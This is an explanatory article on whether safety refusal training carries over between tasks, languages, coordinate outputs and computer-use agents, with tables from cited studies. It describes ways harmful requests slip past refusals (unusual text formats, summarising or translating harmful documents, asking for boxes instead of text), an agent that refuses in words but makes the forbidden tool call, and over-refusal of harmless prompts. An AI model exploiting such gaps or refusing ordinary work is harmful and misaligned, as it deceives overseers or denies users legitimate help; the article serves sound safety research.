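# Negative transfer and interference when safety data is spread across many tasks

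## What are transfer, interference and refusal?

Negative transfer occurs when training a machine-learning model on one task makes it worse at another than it would have been without that training. It can happen in any model that uses the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for several tasks. A large language model uses one set of parameters to answer questions, summarise, translate, write code and operate software tools. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, using examples of how to respond to harmful or borderline prompts. These examples, called safety data, are usually mixed with a larger body of helpfulness data, which teaches ordinary tasks. The safety share is the fraction of the mixture that is safety data.

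A developer with a fixed number of safety examples can make them all chat questions or spread them across several task types, such as summarising, translating and coding. Spreading them could teach the model to recognise harm in any task, but it could also leave too few examples of each type for the model to learn from them well. Safety training may also reduce the model's general ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax, and training for helpfulness may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

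### How a model learns to refuse

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this prediction on a smaller set of prompts and ideal answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a second model trained to judge answers, or from a simple deterministic function, such as a check that a piece of code runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the latter a verifiable reward.

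Safety data can be used at every stage after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning it is a harmful prompt with a written refusal, in preference optimisation it is a refusal paired with a harmful answer and marked as the better of the two, and in reinforcement learning it is a prompt with a rule for scoring the model's response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used two of these stages for GPT-5. For fine-tuning, OpenAI placed the relevant safety policy before each prompt, collected a reasoning model's answers, discarded the unsafe ones, and trained on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. The examples cover three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts the content, and a polite refusal with alternatives. In reinforcement learning,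 each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is $h \times s$. The reward is therefore 0 for a very helpful answer with a safety score of 0, and only 0.1 for a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.1.

### One harmful request, three task types

A user can ask a model outright for instructions for breaking into a building, and the desired refusal is a reply that declines to give them. The user can also paste in a manual that already contains the instructions and ask for a three-sentence summary or a French translation. *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) built safety data for such cases from 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Before training on this data, Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, summarised a break-in manual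 on request. Afterwards, it replied that it could not summarise the article because the article gave instructions for illegal acts. The matching refusal for translation declines to translate the manual for the same reason.

Not everyone wants those last two refusals. In the October edition of its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to refuse direct requests for harmful instructions but to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies. OpenAI argues that a translation adds little risk because the user already has the text, and that content moderators and others need such work done. The model must still not add harmful detail or correct the instructions, and it must never reproduce sexual content involving minors. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026)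 likewise count a refusal to translate a sensitive sentence as an error.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They argue that models should refuse to translate harmful material, citing a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material harmful to the public interest. When they gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts to translate, the models produced harmful output in about 51% of attempts on average. Under OpenAI's rule, many of those translations would be correct behaviour. Whether it is desirable for refusal to carry over from chat to translation therefore depends on the developer's policy, and an experiment has to specify that policy before its results can be interpreted.

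### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each task trained on and a column for each task tested. The figures in this one are invented. Each is an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answers, so lower is safer. In this example, the developer wants the model to refuse harmful prompts in all three tasks.

| Safety data trained on | Tested on answering | Tested on summarising | Tested on translating |
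|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Answering | 5 | 70 | 80 |
| Summarising | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Translating | 60 | 45 | 10 |

The top row is the baseline. The 5, 15 and 10 on the diagonal show only that the model learned the task it was trained on. Training on summarising also lowers the ASR for translation from 80 to 40, which is positive transfer. Training on answering leaves the ASR for translation at 80, so nothing has transferred. Training on translation raises the ASR for direct questions from 50 to 60, which is negative transfer. An extra column for mathematics scores, for example, would show the safety tax in the same way.

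Fu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on five tasks: summarising, translation, sentiment analysis, correcting upper and lower case, and judging whether one sentence follows another. They trained on one task at a time and averaged the results over the other four. Llama2-7B processed 93.5% of harmful documents in the other tasks after training on ten summarising examples, and 38.0% after training on 500. That is strong positive transfer, but the average could hide a task that got worse, and with a test set of 100 documents a gap of a few points means little.

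*Negative transfer* can mean harm between tasks that a model learns together, harm in either direction between tasks that it learns one after another, or harm from pretrained knowledge to a later task, as *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes. Many authors also use *interference* as a synonym, according to *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018). It is clearer to use negative transfer for the result, a worse score, and interference for its cause, the process in which updates for one objective undo or obstruct progress on another.

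### Dilution, interference and over-refusal

Refusal can weaken on a task through dilution, without any interference. Suppose a developer has 1,000 safety examples, all about summarising, and replaces them with 200 for each of five tasks. Refusal in summarising may then weaken simply because the model has trained on fewer summarising examples. Fu and colleagues divided their data the same way when they trained on all five tasks together, with a fifth of the examples from each.

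If dilution caused the loss, restoring the 1,000 summarising examples while keeping the new ones for the other tasks should remove it. If refusal in summarising still falls short of its old level, the examples for the other tasks are interfering with it. An experiment that holds only the total number of safety examples fixed cannot separate dilution from interference, and positive transfer between the tasks can hide both.

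Over-refusal is refusal that spreads to harmless requests. Fu and colleagues saw it in Llama1-7B. After training with ten refusal examples for summarising, the model still summarised 99% of a set of harmless news articles. With 1,000 refusal examples it summarised only 22%, even though the training mixture also held 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. Llama2-7B summarised 98% after the same training. A transfer table that contains only harmful prompts would not show this over-refusal, so Llama1-7B's behaviour would look like a success.

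### The first-order rule for interference

Interference has a simple mathematical description for a single training step. The loss on a task is a number that measures how badly the model does on that task's examples. For a refusal example it is high when the model gives the desired refusal a low probability. Write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters and $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on task $i$. The gradient, $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$, is a list of the same length, in which each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

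$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_i$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To find the effect on another task $j$, treat its loss as a straight line near the current parameters. For a small change $d$ in the parameters, this first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$L_j(\theta + d) \approx L_j(\theta) + g_j \cdot d$$

The dot product $g_j \cdot d$ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The change here is $d = -\eta\, g_i$, and substituting it gives the rule:

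$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\; g_i \cdot g_j$$

If the dot product is positive, a step on task $i$ also lowers the loss on task $j$. If it is zero, the gradients are perpendicular and the loss on task $j$ does not change, to a first approximation. If it is negative, the loss on task $j$ rises, and the two tasks are in gradient conflict. When $j = i$, the change in loss is $-\eta\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, which is never positive, so a small enough step on a task does not harm that task.

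Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a coding gradient of $(3, 1)$ and a safety gradient of $(-2, 1)$. Their dot product is $-6 + 1 = -5$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, a step on coding lowers the coding loss by about 0.1 and raises the safety loss by about 0.05. If the model trains on both at once, using the sum of the gradients, $(1, 2)$, the coding loss falls by only 0.05 and the safety loss does not change, because the safety examples only cancel the damage from the coding examples. Training on a mixture usually minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, so dilution and interference can add to each other: with a smaller share of safety data, the safety loss in this example would rise.

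Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* and test it on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, then checked whether it had forgotten questions it had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36.0% of the questions with the most strongly negative dot products and 0.9% of those with the most weakly negative ones. Most of their other comparisons showed the same pattern, but on medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B forgot 12.6% of one group and 11.1% of the other. These are tests of factual recall, so they support the rule in general but don't show how strongly safety and helpfulness gradients conflict.

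The straight-line approximation is good only for small steps, because gradients change as the parameters move. The error it ignores grows with $\eta^2$, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) makes explicit. For example, the loss $L(\theta) = \theta^2$ has gradient 2 at $\theta = 1$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the approximation predicts that the loss will fall by 0.04, and it falls by 0.0396. With $\eta = 1.5$, the approximation predicts a fall of 6, but the loss rises by 3 because the step overshoots the minimum at $\theta = 0$ and lands at $\theta = -2$.

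Fine-tuning often stays close enough to its starting point for first-order approximations to be useful. In *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024), a first-order estimate of model outputs had an error of at most 3.5% when the parameters moved by up to 10%. This was a favourable case because the starting model had already been trained on all the tasks. A full training run takes thousands of steps, and many optimisers rescale the gradient before using it, so a dot product between gradients describes only the moment in training when it was measured.

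Dot products also grow with the length of the gradients, which makes them awkward to compare across models. Many researchers therefore report cosine similarity, for which *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) gives the standard formula:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is about −0.71 for the coding and safety gradients above. Unrelated directions in a space of billions of parameters are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is usually close to zero. Cosine similarity keeps the sign of the dot product but discards its size, which determines how much the other loss changes.

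Definitions of conflict differ slightly as well. *CRLoMTL* (2026) compares the gradients of two tasks with each other, while *PiKE* (2025) compares each task's gradient with the combined gradient of the whole mixture. The coding and safety gradients conflict under the first definition but not the second, because the dot product of the safety gradient with the combined gradient is exactly zero. *CRLoMTL* also lists imbalance between tasks and differences in their difficulty as causes of negative transfer, so a worse score alone does not prove gradient conflict.

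### Why refusal needs two measures

ASR covers only harmful prompts, so a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero even though it is useless. The over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and it is zero for a model that answers every prompt, including the harmful ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models. Their harmful compliance rate is close to ASR, but it counts only unsafe output, so a harmless reply to a harmful prompt does not count against the model. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a large collection of prompts for testing over-refusal, rounded to one decimal place:

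| Model | Harmful compliance rate (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7 | 0.3 |

Airavata-7B refused two in five harmless prompts and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.032). Because that figure compares finished models from different developers, it does not rule out a trade-off within a single model as its developer adds safety data. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in two of its own models. In cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

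The choice of test prompts also matters. XSTest, which is older and smaller than OR-Bench, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). OR-Bench extends this approach to 80,000 prompts. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that XSTest's creators traced false refusals largely to alarming words in innocent sentences.

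The two rates also need different measurement methods. A classifier that looks for harmful text will correctly label a needless refusal as safe, so it cannot detect over-refusal. For this reason, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a safety classifier for ASR and a search for stock refusal phrases for over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas instead use two large language models as judges, because phrase matching misses partial and indirect refusals. Their judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so small differences in ASR between papers that use different judges are weak evidence of a real difference.

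## Does refusal carry over from one kind of task to another?

Safety data covers only some of the things a model can do, so developers depend on refusal spreading from the tasks in the data to the rest. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that it often fails to spread because of what they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses much larger and more varied data than safety training does, so the model has abilities that no safety example covers. When a harmful request uses one of those abilities, the model complies as it would with any other request.

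Wei and colleagues' clearest example is an unusual text format that GPT-4 could read and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. Each model answered 3% of 32 harmful prompts in plain English. In the unusual format, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 3%, because it usually failed to understand the request, but GPT-4 answered 34%. Because greater ability had made the model less safe, they argued that scale alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play prompt they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it answered 38% of the prompts in the unusual format.

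OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data, so Wei and colleagues had to infer gaps in the data from the models' behaviour. A direct test requires controlling the training data, which several papers from 2026 do.

### Summaries and translations in 2023

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models refused at different rates depending on the task. They paired 6,985 harmful documents with prompts for several ordinary tasks. Llama2-7B summarised about 26% of the documents, answered questions on about 13% and translated about 8% into Chinese. Llama2-13B also refused translation most often and summarising least often. Gemini Pro summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated 4.

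Their suggested explanation is that developers teach helpfulness with many kinds of task but teach safety mainly with direct questions. They also found that models refused to summarise short documents more often than long ones, which fits this explanation if safety data consists mostly of short prompts. The high refusal rate for translation fits less well, since safety data centred on questions would presumably contain little translation. Refusal rates also did not match how harmful the output would be. Llama2-7B agreed to summarise documents more often than to label their sentiment, even though a summary keeps much of a document's harmful content and a sentiment label keeps almost none.

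The ranking of tasks has not proved stable. The nine newer models that Chu and colleagues tested produced harmful translations in about half of their attempts, although with different texts and a different measure. The 2023 observation that a model may refuse a document in one task and process it in another still holds.

### From written answers to coordinates

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Many can also do visual grounding, which means answering with the coordinates of a point in the image or a box around an object. A robot or a program that clicks on a screen can act on those coordinates directly.

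Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair use the same image and question, but one asks for a written answer and the other for a point or a box. In one pair, the question is which group of people in a street scene uses drugs, which the model could answer only by relying on a stereotype. The model declined to generalise in writing, but returned a box when asked for one.

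They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 62.9% of directly harmful requests in writing and 19.4% when the same requests were posed as grounding tasks. The rates were 75.9% and 16.7% for requests that relied on social bias, and 43.8% and 12.7% for requests that would make a robot cause harm. Every model refused less often on grounding tasks in all three areas. Claude had the narrowest gap on direct harm, refusing 93.6% of requests in writing and 74.1% as grounding tasks.

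Models asked for coordinates have no obvious way to refuse, which could explain the gap. To check this, the researchers added a system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests and gave them a dummy box to return as a refusal. Claude's refusal rate on social bias grounding tasks rose from 40.9% to 67.8%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 15.0% to 11.8%, and VisionReasoner-7B's stayed below 5% in every area. The lack of a way to refuse was therefore not the main problem for these two open models.

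They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures. The full mixture contained 100 refusals of grounding requests and 20 refusals of written questions, along with harmless examples. One variant dropped all the grounding safety data, and another dropped all the written safety data. The figures are refusal rates in percent, and the last column gives over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image questions that models tend to refuse.

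| Safety data | Grounding: direct harm | Grounding: bias | Grounding: robots | Written: direct harm | Written: bias | Written: robots | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Written only | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Grounding only | 94.2 | 91.7 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 84.8 | 55.0 |

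Training on grounding refusals raised refusal of written questions in all three areas, but training on written refusals lowered grounding refusal. The comparison is uneven because the written-only mixture had a fifth as many refusals. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 examples were enough to raise written refusal, so quantity alone cannot explain the failure to transfer. Their argument holds for direct harm and robot safety, but written refusal on bias did not rise. A run with 100 written refusals would have been a stronger test.

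The written-only mixture also kept the ordinary grounding examples, which train the model to return a box whenever a prompt asks for one. The full mixture had 1,548 of them. Without grounding refusals to offset them, these examples may have pushed grounding refusal below its starting point. If so, the drop is interference from helpfulness data that the written refusals failed to prevent.

The model trained only on grounding safety data refused 55.0% of the harmless questions on MOSSBench, so part of its gain on harmful written questions may come from a general tendency to refuse. A separate version of Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence of real transfer. Its training included no refusals of written questions, and it learned to put its refusals inside the coordinate format. It still refused more harmful written questions than the original model in every area, with the refusal rate for robot safety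 rising from 45.7% to 88.4%, and it refused 27.0% of the harmless questions on MOSSBench.

The robot requests also test transfer to a new subject, because none of the training data dealt with robot safety. Training on both forms still raised grounding refusal on these requests from 4.9% to 68.9%, so refusal carried over fairly well to a new subject when the form of output stayed the same. The model refused 97.2% of requests to harm a person, but only 59.0% of requests to damage the robot and 64.0% of requests to damage property.

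### Agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so it too can do harm without writing a harmful answer. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained such an agent from Qwen3.5-9B. Their data consists of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent saw and did during a task, and it has three parts:

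- 2,199 capability trajectories, in which the agent completes an ordinary task.
- 460 risk-handling trajectories, in which the user's request is harmless but the screen contains a hazard, such as a fake website. The agent avoids the hazard and finishes the task.
- 81 refusal trajectories, in which the agent stops because the request is harmful or no safe way to complete it exists.

They measured ability on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, where the instructions look harmless but cause harm when carried out in context. The safety score is the attack-avoidance rate, which is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR), so higher is safer. The trained versions all had the same number of training steps.

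| Training data | Tasks completed on OSWorld (%) | Attack avoidance on OS-BLIND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 41.80 | 5.00 |
| Capability only | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Capability and risk handling | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Capability and refusals | 48.48 | 67.70 |
| Capability and extra refusals | 43.21 | 66.70 |
| All three kinds | 49.72 | 66.30 |

Removing the 81 refusals from the full mixture cut attack avoidance from 66.30% to 13.00%, although they made up only 3% of the trajectories. The 460 risk-handling trajectories alone did little to improve this score. They look more like the test than the refusals do, since they also combine a harmless instruction with a risky situation, but in all of them the agent finishes the task rather than stopping.

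Risk-handling data helped the agent remain useful. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with extra refusal examples, the agent avoided attacks about as well as before, but the share of OSWorld tasks it completed fell from 49.72% to 43.21%. The agent seems to need examples of continuing safely as well as examples of stopping.

OS-BLIND records only whether the harm happened, so it doesn't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a safe completion of the task or an agent that lost track of the task. It therefore probably understates what the model learned from the risk-handling data. Kang and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.5-9B could already refuse, but in their view its training as an agent had included no examples of when to do so. In 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira described a related failure in which language-model agents refused a request in their written reply but made the forbidden tool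 call anyway.

### From one language to another

Refusal transfers between languages much more easily. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B-it on safety data in several languages and tested it on one they had left out. They repeated this for Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali. The average attack success rate (ASR) in the omitted language fell from 3.66% to 0.66% on translated prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 10.10% to 3.87% on MultiJail, a harder multilingual set. On MultiJail, Nepali improved from 13.65% to 2.86%, but Bengali only from 13.02% to 7.30%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the untrained model's Bengali ASR on MultiJail as 20.32% instead of 13.02%, so small differences between languages deserve little weight.

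Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran a larger test. They trained three models on safety data in 43 languages besides English, together with harmless prompts and general instructions. They then tested the models on translations of 200 harmful requests from a different collection, both in those 43 languages and in 16 that the safety data did not include. These are the average ASRs in percent:

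| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | New languages, before | New languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

After training, average results in the new languages were at most 1.2 points worse than in the trained ones. These averages hide at least one failure, in Amharic, a training language where Olmo-3-7B's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's refusals of harmless requests outside English also rose, from 2.7% to 19.8%, so some of its improvement on harmful prompts may come from refusing indiscriminately. Apertus-8B became safer and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

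Transferring refusal from 43 languages to 16 more is easier than transferring it from English alone. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of their harmful prompts in English but 13.7% of them in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. A low attack success rate in English is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other languages. The wide spread of languages in the safety data may partly explain why refusal carried over to the 16 new ones.

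### Shared safety neurons and pathways

Two groups have looked inside models for components that could carry refusal from one language to another. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined a neuron as a single row or column of the model's attention matrices and scored each one by how much the output changed when they switched it off. For each language, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores on harmful prompts and excluded those that also ranked in the top 3% for harmless prompts. The remaining neurons are that language's safety neurons, and those also in the English set are its shared safety neurons.

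Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) on translated AdvBench prompts from 15.60% to 41.46%. Switching off only the shared neurons raised it from 18.14% to 27.60% in the languages other than English, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The shared neurons clearly matter, but some parts of refusal may be specific to one language, since switching off the full sets had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that languages sharing more safety neurons with English tended to be safer.

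Miao and colleagues traced links between safety neurons in neighbouring feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Disabling the links that a language shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's ASR on translated AdvBench prompts from 32.54% to 91.67%, while disabling random links gave an ASR of 32.33%. They also tried training only the parameters on the English safety pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model. This lowered the ASR of all three models more than training an equal number of random pathways did. On MultiJail, Qwen3-8B's ASR fell from 28.11% to 8.29% with the safety pathways and to 26.94% with random ones.

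These experiments are good evidence that models use some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse in different languages. The two groups found important components in different parts of the same models, so the experiments do not identify a single mechanism that controls refusal. Neither group compared tasks such as summarising and coding, so the overlap may be smaller between tasks than between languages.

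### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could fail to refuse in a new task because it does not register the harm, or because it registers the harm without connecting it to a refusal. Researchers can look for these two signals separately in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for every token at every layer. They collect activations for harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the averages:

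$$v_{\ell,t} = \mu^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,t} - \mu^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,t}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the token position, and each $\mu$ is the average activation over one set of prompts. The result is a direction in activation space.

Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a refusal direction. They took activations from the position just after the user's instruction, according to *HARC* (2026). Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

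Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the one for refusal. It comes from the last token of the instruction, slightly before the position used for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the instruction. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classes as harmless. When refusal fails to transfer to another kind of task, the model may be complying with a request that it internally classes as harmful.

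VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before giving coordinates, appears to be such a case. On requests involving social bias, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it returned a target in more than 99% of its answers. In many of these cases, the model had evidently detected the problem but failed to reflect this in its output.

Shayegani and colleagues also measured where requests fall along the refusal direction. They scaled it so that the average harmless reference prompt scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. For an activation $h$, that gives

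$$c(h) = \frac{(h - \mu^{\text{harmless}}) \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

Before safety training, VisionReasoner-7B's activations for harmful grounding requests lay close to those for the harmless reference prompts, while its activations for the matching written requests extended further towards those for the harmful reference prompts. Training moved the activations for both kinds of harmful request towards the harmful side, with grounding requests moving further, and left those for harmless requests in place. Activations were measured at the final token of the prompt, so they reflect readiness to refuse more directly than recognition of harm. The study did not measure the separate harmfulness direction.

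The form of the output might also weaken the harm signal itself. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Suppose the model refuses when a harm score $w \cdot h$ passes some threshold. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $u$ changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha u) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot u)$$

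If $w \cdot u$ is negative, the score falls even when the vector is unrelated to safety. In the experiments, a vector that made a model write in JSON, a structured data format, also moved harmful prompts towards the region that harmless ones usually occupy. Qwen3-VL-8B gives its boxes in JSON, so a similar shift could contribute to its low refusal rate for grounding. This is uncertain because adding a vector to the activations is a stronger intervention than asking for JSON in a prompt.

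### What predicts transfer?

A model's skill at a task is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse harmful requests in that task. A model needs skill to do harm, as GPT-4 showed with the unusual text format, but gaining skill does not by itself teach it to refuse. Capability training raised the OSWorld score of Kang and colleagues' agent by 7 points, but its attack avoidance score by less than 2. In the grounding experiment, training on both forms of safety data raised refusal of directly harmful requests from 9.7% to 96.5%, while accuracy at locating objects stayed at about 65%.

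Similarity between prompts only partly predicts whether refusal transfers. Refusal transferred easily between languages and fairly well between subjects, and in *Cross-Task Defense* it transferred from summarising to other tasks on the same kind of document. In all these cases, the model could refuse in a form of output it had been trained to produce. Refusal did not carry over when the output changed from text to coordinates, even though the image and the question stayed the same. Training on risk-handling trajectories also failed to teach the agent to stop in the OS-BLIND tests, although the trajectories resembled those tests. The response a model has learned to produce to harm seems to matter at least as much as how the request looks.

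A shared internal representation is probably necessary for transfer, but not sufficient. Refusals given as coordinates strengthened refusal in writing, and languages depend on some of the same neurons, which would be hard to explain if every task had its own mechanism. But refusal did not transfer from writing to coordinates, so a new task does not automatically use the shared representation. The simplest explanation for both results is a common refusal mechanism that models must learn to use for each form of output. This would also explain why 81 trajectories, or 100 grounding refusals, had such large effects, since the models could already refuse and only needed to learn that refusal applied to those tasks.

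*HARC* offers some support for this account, since fine-tuning that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together made models safer without reducing their general abilities. The account would be hard to defend if models did not represent harm at all in the tasks where they fail to refuse. Measuring both directions on the same grounding requests, before and after training on written refusals alone, would test this.

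## Does spreading the same safety data over more tasks help or hurt?

Suppose a developer has 500 refusal examples and wants a model to refuse harmful requests in five tasks. Using 100 examples for each task risks dilution, but it could also help the model generalise. If every refusal in the training data follows a request for a summary, the model may learn to refuse only requests for summaries. If the refused requests come from five tasks, they have little in common except their harmful content, so the model is more likely to learn a rule about the content.

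### What dilution predicts

A simple model makes the two predictions easier to compare. Let $N$ be the number of refusal examples and $k$ the number of tasks, and suppose that an example from one task is worth $\tau$ examples from another. If $\tau = 0$, nothing transfers, and if $\tau = 1$, examples from different tasks are interchangeable. When the developer puts all $N$ examples into one task, that task gets the benefit of $N$ examples and every other task gets the benefit of $\tau N$. When the developer divides them equally, every task gets the benefit of

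$$\frac{N}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\tau\bigr)$$

With $N = 500$, $k = 5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, concentrating the data on one task is worth 500 examples to that task and 250 to each of the other four, while dividing it equally is worth 300 to each task. The average is 300 either way, so spreading only shifts some of the benefit from one task to the other four. If extra examples bring diminishing returns, spreading would still help overall, because the four tasks with less data would together gain more than the first task would lose.

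Generalisation leads to the stronger prediction that each example teaches more when the tasks are varied. In this model, a task can do better when it gets a fifth of the examples than when it gets all of them only if $\tau > 1$, meaning that examples from other tasks teach refusal better than the task's own. Such a result would be hard to explain by dilution.

### Five document tasks on a fixed budget

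In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu and colleagues made this comparison with their five document tasks. They fine-tuned Llama1-7B and Llama2-7B on 20,000 harmless instructions and between 10 and 2,000 refusals, so the safety share ran from 0.05% to about 9%. For a single task with instruction $a$, training makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y_i^+ \mid x_i^+) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i^- \mid a, x_i^-)$$

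Here $x^+$ is a harmless prompt and $y^+$ its helpful answer, while $x^-$ is a harmful document and $y^-$ a refusal to process it. Mixed training replaces the second sum with one that runs over all $k$ tasks, with $B$ refusals for each:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y_i^- \mid a_j, x_i^-)$$

In the experiment, each task supplied 20% of the refusals, so $B = N/5$ and the totals match. Without that detail, the formula would also fit mixed runs with five times as many refusals.

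Case conversion, in which the model corrects the capital letters in a text, showed the clearest gain. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful documents that each model processed, so lower is safer. In the one-task runs, all the refusals were for case conversion.

| Refusals in training | Llama2-7B, one task | Llama2-7B, five tasks | Llama1-7B, one task | Llama1-7B, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
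| 10 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 72 | 99 | 99 |
| 500 | 75 | 30 | 74 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 52 | 72 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 85 | 58 | 90 | 22 |

The same figures roughly separate the effect of dilution from that of transfer. With only 100 case conversion refusals, Llama2-7B processed 90% of the documents. Adding 400 more case conversion refusals lowered this to 75%, but adding 400 refusals from the other four tasks lowered it to 30%. Dilution therefore raised the processing rate by about 15 points, while transfer from the other tasks lowered it by 60, so $\tau$ was greater than 1 in the simple model. Llama1-7B shows the same pattern, with rates of 99%, 74% and 20%.

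Case conversion is a favourable example for mixing because training on its own refusals worked so poorly. After training on 500 of them, Llama2-7B processed 75% of harmful documents in case conversion, but only 59.5% on average in the other four tasks. This may be because correcting capitals is close to copying, so the model can do it without taking the document's content into account. Fu and colleagues report that mixing improved safety on nearly all the tasks, but that the mixed models still processed many harmful documents. They tried only equal numbers of examples from each task, and suggest that some tasks may need more than others.

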